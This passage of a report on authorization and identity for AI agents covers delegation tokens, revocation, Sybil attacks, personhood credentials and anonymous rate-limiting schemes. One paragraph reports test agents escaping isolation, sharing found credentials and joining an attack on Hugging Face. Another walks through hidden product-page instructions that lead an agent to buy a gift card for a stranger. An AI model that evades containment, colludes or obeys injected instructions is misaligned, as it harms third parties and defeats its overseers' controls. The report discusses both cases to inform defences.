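South judged that OAuth works well for agents when one organisation controls the services they use and the user is present. It works less well when an agent moves between companies, runs unattended for days, or serves several people at once. In a shared chat channel, for example, an agent might take instructions from an intern and a director with different permissions. South found no popular protocol for that case, and the token described above can identify only one customer.

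### What South and colleagues added

South and colleagues wanted any service an agent visits to be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. In their design, the user issues a credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, information about the user, and signatures. To let sites keep most of their existing systems, they proposed this as an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect, which services use to exchange information about who has signed in.

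The agent's properties are the most unusual part. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent signs in to a patient portal with a basic login. The portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video. The agent can read only text, so it bases its recommendation on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Such a list would help only if its author was honest and kept it up to date.

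South and colleagues also suggested separate credentials for a person's work and private life, so that an assistant can't use office documents to fill in a personal form. Their proposal would also turn permissions written in ordinary language into fixed rules that people can audit. This translation can introduce mistakes, since a request like "get me some decent boots, nothing crazy" has to become a spending limit before a shop can enforce it.

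### Credentials without a central issuer

The shop in the example trusts its own authorization server, but a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim may have no server that both sides trust. One alternative combines decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials.

The holder creates a decentralised identifier from a public key, without a registrar. Anyone can use the identifier to look up the public key, and the holder proves ownership of the identifier by signing with the matching private key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its subject, which the holder keeps in a digital wallet and shows on request.

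A customer could use her own key to sign a credential that lets her agent spend $150 on boots before Friday. The agent would present the credential and prove that it controls the identifier named in it. The shop could check both signatures by itself. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, compared such a credential to a sealed letter of authority that works even offline, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

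*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that centrally issued identifiers, such as email addresses, suit agents badly because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that distrust one another and share no registrar. This is a reasonable case for letting agents make their own identifiers, but those identifiers are useless for counting operators, since Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid ones at negligible cost.

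To connect the customer's key to a person with a bank account, the shop still needs its own records or a credential from an issuer it trusts, such as a bank or a government. A hacker who takes over an issuer can certify almost anything. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, the hacker certifies an agent whose model someone has secretly replaced.

Ramil and colleagues would therefore add a fingerprint of the agent's model and a profile of its behaviour, so that a change in behaviour could reveal that the model had been replaced. The studies of Moltbook are a reason for caution, because researchers disagreed even about whether irregular posting indicated people or software. A fingerprint also can't distinguish between members of a fleet that all run on the same model.

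### When agents hand work to other agents

An agent with a large task may pass parts of it to sub-agents, which may pass on parts of their own. Suppose the secretary of a running club tells her assistant to buy equipment for a race:

| Link | Who authorises whom | Purpose | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secretary authorises assistant | Buy race equipment | $1,000 | Friday, 18:00 |
| 2 | Assistant authorises shopping agent | Buy shoes at one shop | $600 | Today, 18:00 |
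| 3 | Shopping agent authorises delivery agent | Book a courier for the shoes | $40 | Today, 13:00 |

Each link grants less authority than the one before, so someone who takes over the delivery agent can waste $40 on couriers but can't buy shoes. The courier company should be able to check all three links, because the last one is invalid if the secretary never authorised the assistant. South warned that such chains currently lack a clear way to narrow permissions.

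One method is for each agent to exchange its token at an authorization server for a narrower one made out to the next agent. The server records the chain by placing one `act` field inside another, with the current agent on the outside:

```
"sub": "club-secretary",
"act": { "sub": "delivery-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent",
                  "act": { "sub": "assistant" } } }
```

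The courier company then relies on the server for the history. Under the rules of Token Exchange, the earlier agents in the list are for information only, so the company may not base its decision on them. According to NIST, a newer specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the original authorization along the chain and help ensure that it narrows.

In the other method, each party signs a grant to the next. The courier company checks three signatures and compares the limits itself. This needs no shared server, but the company has to understand the format of every grant.

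Some permissions should not be passed on. Eichholtzer recommended that every grant record whether the recipient may delegate it further, along with who gave it, for whom, for which acts and for how long.

### Cancelling authority that has already spread

Each token in the chain must also expire no later than the one before it. Suppose instead that each agent may issue one-hour tokens regardless of when its own token expires. The assistant's token expires at 13:00. At 12:59 it gives the shopping agent a token valid until 13:59, and at 13:58 the shopping agent gives the delivery agent one valid until 14:58. The secretary's permission now lasts almost two hours past its limit, and two agents could extend it indefinitely by issuing each other new tokens.

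Suppose the secretary changes her mind at noon. The server can cancel the assistant's token, but if the courier company checks only signatures and expiry times, it will still accept the delivery agent's token until 13:00. If someone has copied the delivery agent, every copy may hold that token.

The company could check with the server, at each request, whether the secretary's original grant is still valid. Or the server could issue tokens that last five minutes and refuse to renew any derived from a cancelled grant. All the copies would then lose access within five minutes, even if nobody knew how many there were. The drawback is extra traffic, since a fleet of 10,000 agents would need 2.88 million renewals a day.

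Operators also forget to cancel credentials after an agent is gone. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists these leftover credentials as a risk, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Another risk it lists is "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions stay the same. Short expiry times do little about drift unless somebody reviews the permissions at renewal.

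### Ten sub-agents with the full limit

Suppose the club's assistant divides the shopping among ten sub-agents and gives each a token for $1,000. No token exceeds the secretary's limit, so each satisfies the rule that authority may never grow along the chain. But together the sub-agents can spend $10,000. If each creates ten more in the same way, those 100 new sub-agents can spend $100,000.

The assistant could instead give each sub-agent $100. That caps the total, but a sub-agent that finds the right shoes for $140 can't buy them, even if the other nine have spent nothing.

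A shared record of what the sub-agents have spent is more flexible, but someone has to keep it. If the sub-agents buy from ten different shops, each shop sees only its own sales and can't track the total. Sub-agents can also exceed the limit by paying at the same time. Suppose they have spent $900 of a $1,000 limit, and two of them each try to spend $80 at the same moment. Both check the balance, find $100 left, and pay, which brings the total to $1,060.

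In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol for the identity company ChainIT that checks such limits at the moment of payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the system checks it against the agent's current authority. If the payment is allowed, the system reserves the money so that no other payment can use it. In the club's case, the first $80 would leave $20, so the system would turn down the second request.

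The system then issues a single-use credential for that payment. The credential contains a short code computed from the payment details, including the payee and the amount, so nobody can use it to pay someone else. The agent never gets unrestricted access to the account. It can make payments within its limits without human approval, but a person must approve a new payee or a larger amount.

This would solve the problem of the ten sub-agents if they all drew on one budget and had no other way to pay. A sub-agent with the club's card number could bypass it. Blackburn and colleagues describe an architecture and illustrate it with scenarios, so we don't yet know how well it works when thousands of agents make payments at once.

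A more general specification, AuthZEN, defines a standard way for services to request a decision from an outside system on whether to allow an action. That system could keep the running total for all ten shops, but it would also have to reserve the money, because simply approving both sub-agents' requests would repeat the $1,060 mistake.

Live checks give up part of the appeal of verifiable credentials, which is that a shop can verify them offline. But a sub-agent's credential can't show how much the other sub-agents have spent since it was signed. This hardly matters for small, fixed permissions, but a shared budget needs an online system that tracks every purchase.

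Governments are also at an early stage. Biometric Update reports that Eichholtzer rated existing public infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. She said the means of confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority are still "to be built".

### NIST's project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project on identifying and authorizing software and AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle delegation, revoke agents' keys, and give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The center was considering standards including OAuth,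 OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

Booth and colleagues limited the project's first phase to agents inside organisations. Excluding outside agents from untrusted sources made the project more manageable, but it left fleets run by spammers out of scope.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told a conference that there were about 650, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST has since decided to cover consumers' agents as well.

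*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for records that the agent can't alter. Traceability could help a service group agents by operator, but the summary mentions no limit on how many agents one person may launch. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

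The project is still at the planning stage. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis and links to a summary of the responses. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. NIST plans demonstrations for organisations and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

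### Valid tokens in the wrong hands

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so a whole fleet of agents can use a single leaked token. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Biometric Update describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during cybersecurity tests, set up an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information.

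A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a private key, so that a thief needs both. This helps if the token leaks from a log, but not if someone copies all of an agent's files, including the key. An operator with valuable tokens should therefore keep the key in hardware that won't release it.

### Consent that is too broad

Delegation also relies on people reading what they approve. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply and to start approving them by reflex. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people sign-in prompts until they tap "allow". If the shop asks for one broad permission to "manage your orders" instead of many separate ones, the customer has less to read, but her agent gets powers it doesn't need.

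NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one possible remedy. A spending limit is probably the most useful permission to ask people for, because they can understand it without knowing OAuth.

### An agent that follows someone else's instructions

Suppose a product page contains hidden instructions for agents to buy a $149 gift card and send the code to a stranger. If the customer's agent follows them, its order lists the right customer and agent, an allowed action, and an amount under the $150 limit. The shop's checks all pass because the agent has permission to place that order.

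The limit has still kept her loss to $149, and a token covering only footwear sent to her saved address would have prevented it. But if the same text fooled 10,000 customers' agents, the thief would collect $1.49 million without exceeding anyone's limit. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". Biometric Update reports that NIST addresses this by combining several of its principles, including narrow permissions and access decisions that follow fixed rules a persuasive web page can't change.

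### A false customer at the start of the chain

A spammer who wants 10,000 favourable reviews can use a script to open 10,000 customer accounts at the shop, each with its own email address, without stealing anything or tricking any agent. Each invented customer then authorises one agent to post a review. The shop's own server signs all the tokens, each of which has a different customer, a different agent, a narrow scope and a short expiry.

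The `act` field may also identify an agent that nobody has checked. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has let any program register with a server and receive credentials. South called this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

South and colleagues accept an email account as a way to identify the person behind an agent, and also mention stronger digital identities and proof of personhood. If the shop required proof that each customer was a distinct person, the spammer would need 10,000 people willing to lend or sell their proof. A customer who only wants to buy boots would have to provide the same proof, unless the shop required it only from people who post reviews.

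## Limiting how many agents one person can run

A shop that wants ten thousand reviews to come from ten thousand people needs somebody to confirm that the reviewers are different people. The shop can't tell from their messages alone, because one person with enough equipment can send everything that ten thousand people would send. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved this for peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files and do calculations for one another.

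### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

Douceur imagined a computer that receives messages from strangers and has to determine how many strangers there are. Without a trusted party to certify identities, it can either test each stranger itself or accept strangers whom others vouch for.

A test can show that two parties are different only if it demands something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as a large amount of computing. If a shop gives every new customer a puzzle that takes a cheap phone one minute, a spammer whose server is 200 times as fast can solve 200 puzzles in that minute and pass as 200 customers. If the shop accepts registrations all day, even one cheap phone could solve 1,440 puzzles a day and have 10,000 accounts within a week. To prevent this repeated use of one machine, the shop would have to test all its customers at the same moment.

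Vouching fails in a similar way. If the shop accepts anyone whom three existing customers recommend, a spammer with three accounts can recommend any number of new ones. Even honest customers don't help much if they test newcomers at different times. With 3,000 honest customers, a spammer with one cheap phone could present a different identity to each group of three and get 1,000 accounts.

Douceur concluded that a network without a trusted party can prevent one person from posing as many only under three conditions, which no large network meets. Everyone must have nearly the same resources, everyone must test everyone else at once, and newcomers must have more recommendations than there are dishonest members.

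Some systems rely implicitly on a trusted party. A network that counts IP addresses, for example, depends on the organisations that assign them, and Douceur warned that a change in how they assign addresses could undermine the network's security. Similarly, a website that allows one account per phone number depends on telephone companies to keep numbers scarce.

A trusted party is necessary but not sufficient. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this party must make sure each person gets only one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing so.

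### What a fleet costs

In practice, a trusted party can make extra identities expensive but not impossible to get. If a site allows k agents per credential and each further credential costs p, then a fleet of N agents costs about:

cost ≈ p × N ÷ k

Suppose a site allows ten agents per credential and a credential costs $50. A spammer who wants 10,000 agents needs 1,000 credentials and pays $50,000, or $5 per agent. If credentials are free, the spammer pays nothing for them, and lowering the cap to one agent per credential would only make the spammer's script request 10,000 credentials instead of 1,000.

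How well an identity check limits a fleet depends on the price of the cheapest additional credential the site accepts. If a shop accepts either a passport or a phone number, a spammer will buy phone numbers, and the passport check won't limit the fleet.

The operator will compare the $5 price with what each agent earns before the site blocks it. If a brand pays $2 for a fake review and each account posts only one, the operator loses money. An agent that empties bank accounts could easily earn back $5, or even $500, so a bank needs to set a much higher price than a shoe shop.

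### What fake accounts cost

Many sites confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers with racks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these fees that gives a measured value for p. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* study that introduced the index, reports that it covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

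| Type of verification | Average price, year to July 2025 | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 | $800 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 | $1,200 |
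| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 | $1,000 |

Sellers could fill such an order, since they keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and the United Kingdom. The prices don't include phones, internet connections or model calls, and some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If the first seller charges for failures, a working account costs nearly five times the listed price. Much of the difference came from using virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block, rather than numbers from physical SIM cards.

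The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Governments can therefore raise the price of a fake account, but this helps a site only if a number's country matters there. Facebook users can't easily see where an account was registered, so a spammer can use a cheap Russian number to post about American elections. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number, which helps to explain why accounts there cost more. In September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers withdrew Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

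### Rate limits, fees, deposits and documents

The best control against fleets would cost an honest person nothing for one agent and a spammer a great deal for each additional one.

| Control | Cost to a person with one agent | Cost of each further identity | How operators get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit per account | None, if the limit is generous | The price of an account | Register more accounts |
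| Phone number | None for most people | About 8 cents to $5 | Buy verifications |
| Fee | The fee | The same fee | Pay it, if the fleet earns more |
| Refundable deposit | Doing without the money for a while | The same, plus the deposit if caught | Behave well until the refund |
| Document check | Some privacy, and a document | The price of a forged or borrowed document | Buy accounts that have passed |
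| Personhood credential | Enrolling once | The price of another person's help | Rent or steal credentials |

A rate limit per account, like the one Moltbook introduced, doesn't limit a fleet unless accounts are scarce.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) objects that fees fall hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the most profitable abuse. Requiring a credit card without charging it is also a weak check, because people can create virtual cards.

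A refundable deposit is fairer to honest users, though they still need the money up front. If the shop held $20 for each account, a spammer would have to deposit $200,000 to run 10,000 accounts, and would lose $60,000 if the shop caught 30% of them. A deposit also avoids the weakness of Douceur's puzzles, because the same money can't back two accounts at once.

Alternatively, a site can charge for each action. Ten thousand reviews at ten cents each cost $1,000 whether they come from one account or 10,000, so a spammer saves nothing by splitting them among accounts. Cloudflare has announced a wallet that would let agents pay for content and services through the x402 payment standard, but Search Engine Journal reported that almost none of the new features worked yet.

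Document checks intrude on honest people's privacy more than the task requires, because the shop only needs to know that a reviewer is a distinct person, not who she is. They are also becoming less reliable. Adler and colleagues noted that AI can produce convincing images of documents and faces, and that criminals can buy photographs of people holding their own passports. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity told Biometric Update that attackers have beaten some camera tests for a live person within 12 months of their introduction. Sada's company sells an alternative, but the market in ready-made accounts supports his point. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler offering TikTok accounts, some labelled as having passed China's real-name check.

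### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues proposed a credential that shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person at most one. It could work like this:

1. A woman shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person and that it hasn't already given her a credential. At some point this must involve something offline, such as visiting an office or holding a passport that required a visit.
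2. The issuer gives her a credential, which she keeps on her phone.
3. When she registers at the shop, her phone proves that she has a valid credential. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, so the shop doesn't see the credential itself.
4. The phone also gives the shop a pseudonym, for instance one computed from a secret in the credential and the shop's name. The result is the same each time she returns, but different at every other site.
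5. If she tries to register again, the shop recognises the pseudonym and can refuse.

The shop could allow her three accounts instead of one, because it can count how often she has used the credential. If it bans her for fake reviews, she can't simply return under another name. An auction site could also use the credential to link all of her agents, so she couldn't have five of them make low offers to mislead a seller about what an item is worth.

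World ID, from Tools for Humanity, applies this idea worldwide. A person can enrol with a device called the Orb, which photographs her irises to check that she hasn't enrolled before. She can then use her phone to prove to a site that she is unique, with a separate identifier for each site. Sada told Biometric Update that World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. At least half therefore haven't been verified in person, so a site that wants one account per person should check which kind of verification a visitor has.

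#### Several issuers

A single issuer could decide who takes part in much of online life, so Adler and colleagues preferred several, each limiting a person to one credential. This raises the cap on how many agents one person can run. If a site accepts five issuers and allows ten agents per credential, the cap is 50. That is still far below 10,000, so the choice of issuers seems worth the higher cap, provided that every issuer checks properly, since one careless issuer could let a spammer run thousands of agents.

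#### Rented and stolen credentials

A spammer can pay people to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expected that if sites let people use credentials without limit, "authentication farms" would emerge, where people pass the personhood check and then hand the account to an AI. A per-site limit makes this more expensive, because each lender can supply only a few accounts. If each lender charged $10 and a site allowed one account per credential, 10,000 accounts would cost $100,000. But people give up little by lending their credentials for a site they never use, such as a shoe shop's.

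Issuers can require people to prove periodically that they still hold the credential, so a renter has to find the lender again. Short expiry periods also limit the use of stolen credentials. However, frequent checks inconvenience honest people, and Adler and colleagues were particularly concerned about older adults who are less comfortable with technology.

Privacy also makes rented credentials harder to detect. If someone uses one credential at a thousand sites in an afternoon, the issuer can't see it, and the sites can't tell they have the same visitor. A ban from one site also has no effect at the others.

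#### Surveillance

These protections are nevertheless the main reason to prefer a personhood credential to a passport scan. Adler and colleagues required that nobody be able to trace a person's activity through the credential, even if the issuer and the sites pooled their records. Biometric Update describes the highest level of Trusted Agent Delegation as having an identifier that is the same everywhere. If the identifier is literally the same everywhere, sites could use it to match their records about a person.

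The cryptography protects only the credential. Sites can still recognise many people by their browser settings, and a government can demand a site's other records. The issuer also has to keep some information from each enrolment so that it can tell whether someone has enrolled before.

#### People without a credential

Adler and colleagues suggested that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax identification number. This would exclude people without a number, just as a scheme based on passports or Orbs would exclude people who have no passport or live far from an Orb. Accepting several kinds of issuer would exclude fewer people, but it would still exclude some.

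A site can also make the credential optional. The shop, for example, could publish every review but count only those from verified people in the average rating. Adler and colleagues mention labels and filters of this kind for social networks.

A delivery firm with 10,000 agents poses a different problem because it isn't a person. If each employee's credential allowed ten agents, the firm would need a thousand employees to enrol. It makes more sense for the shop to give the firm an allowance by contract, but then a spammer can set up companies to get allowances, and p becomes the price of a company that passes the shop's checks.

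### Tokens that limit use without naming the user

A site that fears being overloaded doesn't need to know whether two visitors are the same person, only that each has a limited number of requests. Anonymous tokens provide this. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how they could work for agents, using a protocol called Privacy Pass:

1. A customer signs in to the AI service that runs her agent, and the service confirms that she hasn't used up her allowance, say 100 tokens an hour.
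2. Her software picks a random number for each token, disguises it and sends it to an issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. Her software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The agent gives the number and signature to a site. The site checks the signature and refuses the token if it has seen that number before.

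Neither the issuer nor the site can tell which customer received the token, so the limit depends entirely on the AI service in the first step. If one person can open 10,000 accounts there, that person gets a million tokens an hour. Cloudflare expects services to be careful because an issuer could stop trusting one that allows too many tokens, but the issuer would have to notice the excess first.

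An ordinary token stays valid even after the site discovers an attack. In a newer scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the customer holds a credential with a hidden balance. For each request, her software proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it. The site deducts an amount and issues a new credential, or refuses to issue one if it is confident the request was abusive.

An operator can't use one ACT credential for several requests at the same time, because each request has to finish before the next credential exists. If 10,000 agents shared one credential and each exchange took a tenth of a second, together they could make only ten requests a second. This limit also slows down a legitimate agent that needs to load several pages at once. A related scheme, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, allows simultaneous requests up to a fixed number, but a site can't cancel the credential.

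In Cloudflare's tests, checking an ACT credential and issuing its replacement took a server about 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.04 milliseconds for checking a common type of single-use token. That is acceptable for a purchase, but the total server time becomes large on a site with billions of requests. In the versions Cloudflare tested, the issuer and the site had to share a secret key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare.

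### PACT and MoLE

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would develop Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT is intended to let a site rely on evidence from another site that already knows the visitor. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells VPN subscriptions, which hide customers' IP addresses. Sites often block VPN users because they can't tell one from another. The company could vouch that each user has a paid subscription, and a spammer can't get thousands of those for free.

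The VPN company is then an anchor, as in the proposal by Rescorla and Barnes, and gives the subscriber a few anonymous endorsements. When she visits a shoe shop, her browser exchanges one for a credential with a hidden balance, which the shop can raise if she behaves well or lower if she doesn't. A "moderator" manages the balance, and can be the shop itself or a service that several sites share. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts has endorsed her, but not which one.

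*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a design with the same roles in more technical detail. Its formula for the damage one visitor can do is X × E, where X is the number of requests the visitor can make before losing a credential and E is the number of endorsements the visitor has. A visitor with five endorsements and 200 requests per credential can therefore make 1,000 requests. Each anchor has to limit how many endorsements it gives a person, and each moderator has to consider how many a person could collect across all its anchors.

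#### The weakest anchor

Because the moderator can't see which anchor endorsed a visitor, it has to give all newcomers the same initial allowance. Mozilla acknowledges that in practice this means basing the allowance on the weakest anchor. Suppose one anchor endorses anyone with an account that costs ten cents to verify. A spammer could get 10,000 endorsements for about $1,000 and, at 200 requests each, make two million requests, even if the other anchors required more expensive subscriptions.

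A moderator needs to know which anchor is letting spammers in so that it can stop trusting that anchor. Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports from many visitors to calculate each anchor's rate of abuse without identifying anyone. The July draft of MoLE has only a placeholder for the section on this feedback. Until that section is written, a moderator will probably choose a few well-known anchors. Anyone who steals an anchor's signing key can create unlimited endorsements, which every moderator that trusts the anchor will accept.

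#### What PACT shows about an agent

An agent can use its owner's credential, and Schlesinger and colleagues state that the moderator can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the owner is visiting. The tokens therefore don't prove that a human is "in the loop", although Cloudflare's announcement presented them as a way to do so. If the agent misbehaves, its owner loses access too.

A person could therefore run 10,000 agents under PACT, but they would all share her allowance. A shared allowance is a sensible way to control scraping and floods of requests, where the harm depends on volume. It works less well for reviews, because a person with five endorsements could post five reviews that nobody can link to each other. The shop could require each review to use a credential's whole balance, which would limit her to five reviews, but only a personhood credential could hold her to one.

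A company that runs many agents can act as its own anchor and vouch for them. The delivery firm could do this without giving the shop a credential for each employee. A spammer could also set up an anchor, but moderators don't have to trust it.

#### Objections to PACT

rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that many legitimate visitors have no relationship with an issuer, including users of the anonymity network Tor, security researchers and programs that archive web pages. Mozilla's answer is that a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as now. That works for a person using Tor but not for an archiving program, and sites could make the older route slower once most visitors have endorsements.

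The post also predicts that people will farm tokens to sell and that the remedy will be approved hardware. Google proposed such a system, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. Apple has used approved hardware since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which let iPhone users skip some CAPTCHAs. Mozilla objects that if such tokens became widespread, access to the web would depend on buying expensive devices from a few manufacturers. PACT avoids this by accepting other scarce things, such as subscriptions. But phone verifications sell for ten cents, which suggests that some of these things aren't scarce enough, so there is still pressure to return to approved hardware.

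#### What is deployed

Privacy Pass itself is widely used where a few companies have agreed whom to trust. According to Mozilla, Apple uses it for its Private Relay service, Chrome uses it to hide IP addresses, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches. Cloudflare published a demonstration of ACT in which an agent gets three credits to spend on viewing a pizza menu.

PACT and MoLE are still designs. Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants in a May workshop planned to seek wider comment at an IETF meeting in Vienna. The July draft is the work of individuals and has no formal standing, and the IETF's mailing list for MoLE doesn't belong to a working group. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare said in November that it would deploy MoLE at scale as the standard matures, but gave no date.

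### Limits at AI companies and cloud providers

The companies that supply agents' models and servers could limit how many agents one person runs, instead of leaving every site to count the agents that visit it. An AI company can see payment details and traffic that an individual site can't. Even so, one case shows how difficult it is to limit accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They allegedly used the answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

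The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Ordinary customers could easily reach that number, so a limit per account would have had to be very strict to stop the campaigns. Anthropic instead looked for signs that accounts were acting together, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts. The reseller with 20,000 accounts made this harder by mixing campaign requests with those of unrelated customers.

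Anthropic also reported that when it banned an account, a new one took its place. This is better evidence that operators replace blocked accounts than anything from Moltbook, and Anthropic's checks are far stronger. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent customers had used most. It hasn't published figures showing whether this reduced the number of fraudulent accounts.

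The three companies compete with Anthropic, the source of these claims, and had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek staff to a US House committee. Anthropic's claims about which companies were responsible are harder for outsiders to check than its count of accounts, but only the count matters for judging how well account limits work.

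The resellers also used cloud platforms that offer Claude, so stricter checks by Anthropic alone could have led them to open accounts elsewhere. Anthropic now shares signs of such campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. An operator can also try to buy an account that has already passed a provider's checks. DomainTools found sellers advertising accounts for Amazon's cloud service.

Even a perfectly enforced rule of one account per person wouldn't limit the number of agents. An AI company bills for use, and a customer can run 10,000 agents through a single account if she pays for them. The delivery firm probably does this. To limit fleets, the AI company would have to cap spending or find out what large customers are doing. It could reasonably ask for more identification above a certain volume of use, which wouldn't affect people who run one assistant.

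Downloadable models weaken these controls further. Once an operator has a model's weights, no AI company can close their account or count their requests. Adler and colleagues made this point in 2024, when some such models already ran on ordinary computers. An operator without enough hardware still has to rent it, which gives cloud providers a chance to check who is renting. But the providers would see only that a customer was running a model, not what its agents were doing on other people's sites.

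The companies that Anthropic accused needed Claude in particular because they wanted to copy its abilities. A spammer who wants short reviews of boots can use a small downloadable model on their own hardware. But they still need 10,000 accounts at the shop, so the shop's price for an account limits them whichever model they use.

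## Know-your-agent checks at websites, shops and banks

A shop can make accounts harder to get by finding out who is behind each agent before letting it in. Banks already do this with people under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They check a new customer's identity document, compare the name with sanctions lists, and watch the account for signs of fraud or money laundering. Know your agent (KYA) extends this to software by tying each agent to an owner with a verified identity and to a record of what that owner allows the agent to do.

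No single standard defines what a KYA check must include. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is developing one specification. A community group at W3C, the web's main standards body, plans another, in which agents would disclose details such as their model, owner and software version. Anyone can start a W3C community group, so the plan has no official standing. Companies that verify people's identities also sell KYA products and write much of the material on the subject.

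### The steps of a typical scheme

The identity company Shufti sells one of the fuller schemes, which Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* describes. If a bank used it for a customer whose agent pays her bills, it would work roughly like this:

1. Shufti verifies the customer's identity, much as the bank would for a new account. If the owner is a company, Shufti verifies the company.
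2. The agent receives its own credential, which expires after a set time and which Shufti can revoke.
3. The customer sets a mandate, a record of permitted actions, limits and an expiry date. For example, the agent may view her balance and pay three regular bills of up to $200 each until the end of the year.
4. When the agent makes a request, Shufti identifies the agent, gives it a trust score and compares the request with the mandate.
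5. If the request goes beyond the mandate or looks too risky, the customer has to take a selfie. Software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, which is called a liveness check.
6. Shufti logs the request and the decision, along with any later revocation.

Each business sets its own rules for what agents may do. In Shufti's examples, a gambling site lets agents monitor an account but accepts bets only from the player, and a cryptocurrency exchange lets agents trade up to a limit but not withdraw funds.

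The selfie is the most useful addition to an ordinary delegation token. Hidden instructions on a web page can trick an agent into trying to pay a stranger, but they can't make the customer take a selfie. She still has to notice what she is approving, and a thief can avoid the check by keeping each purchase small. If the mandate allows purchases at any shop and the bank asks for a selfie only above $500, ten purchases of $490 would go through without one.

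The fourth step is the weakest, because the mandate applies only to agents that Shufti recognises, and an agent that uses the customer's password presents no credential. Shufti says it assesses unfamiliar agents by "behavioural biometrics", which usually means how a visitor types and moves around a page. It also says it supported Muse and Dots within a week of their launch. Since Muse gives sites no verifiable identity, Shufti presumably recognises it from its behaviour or its network, which are easier to imitate than a signature.

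### What the sellers claim and what they show

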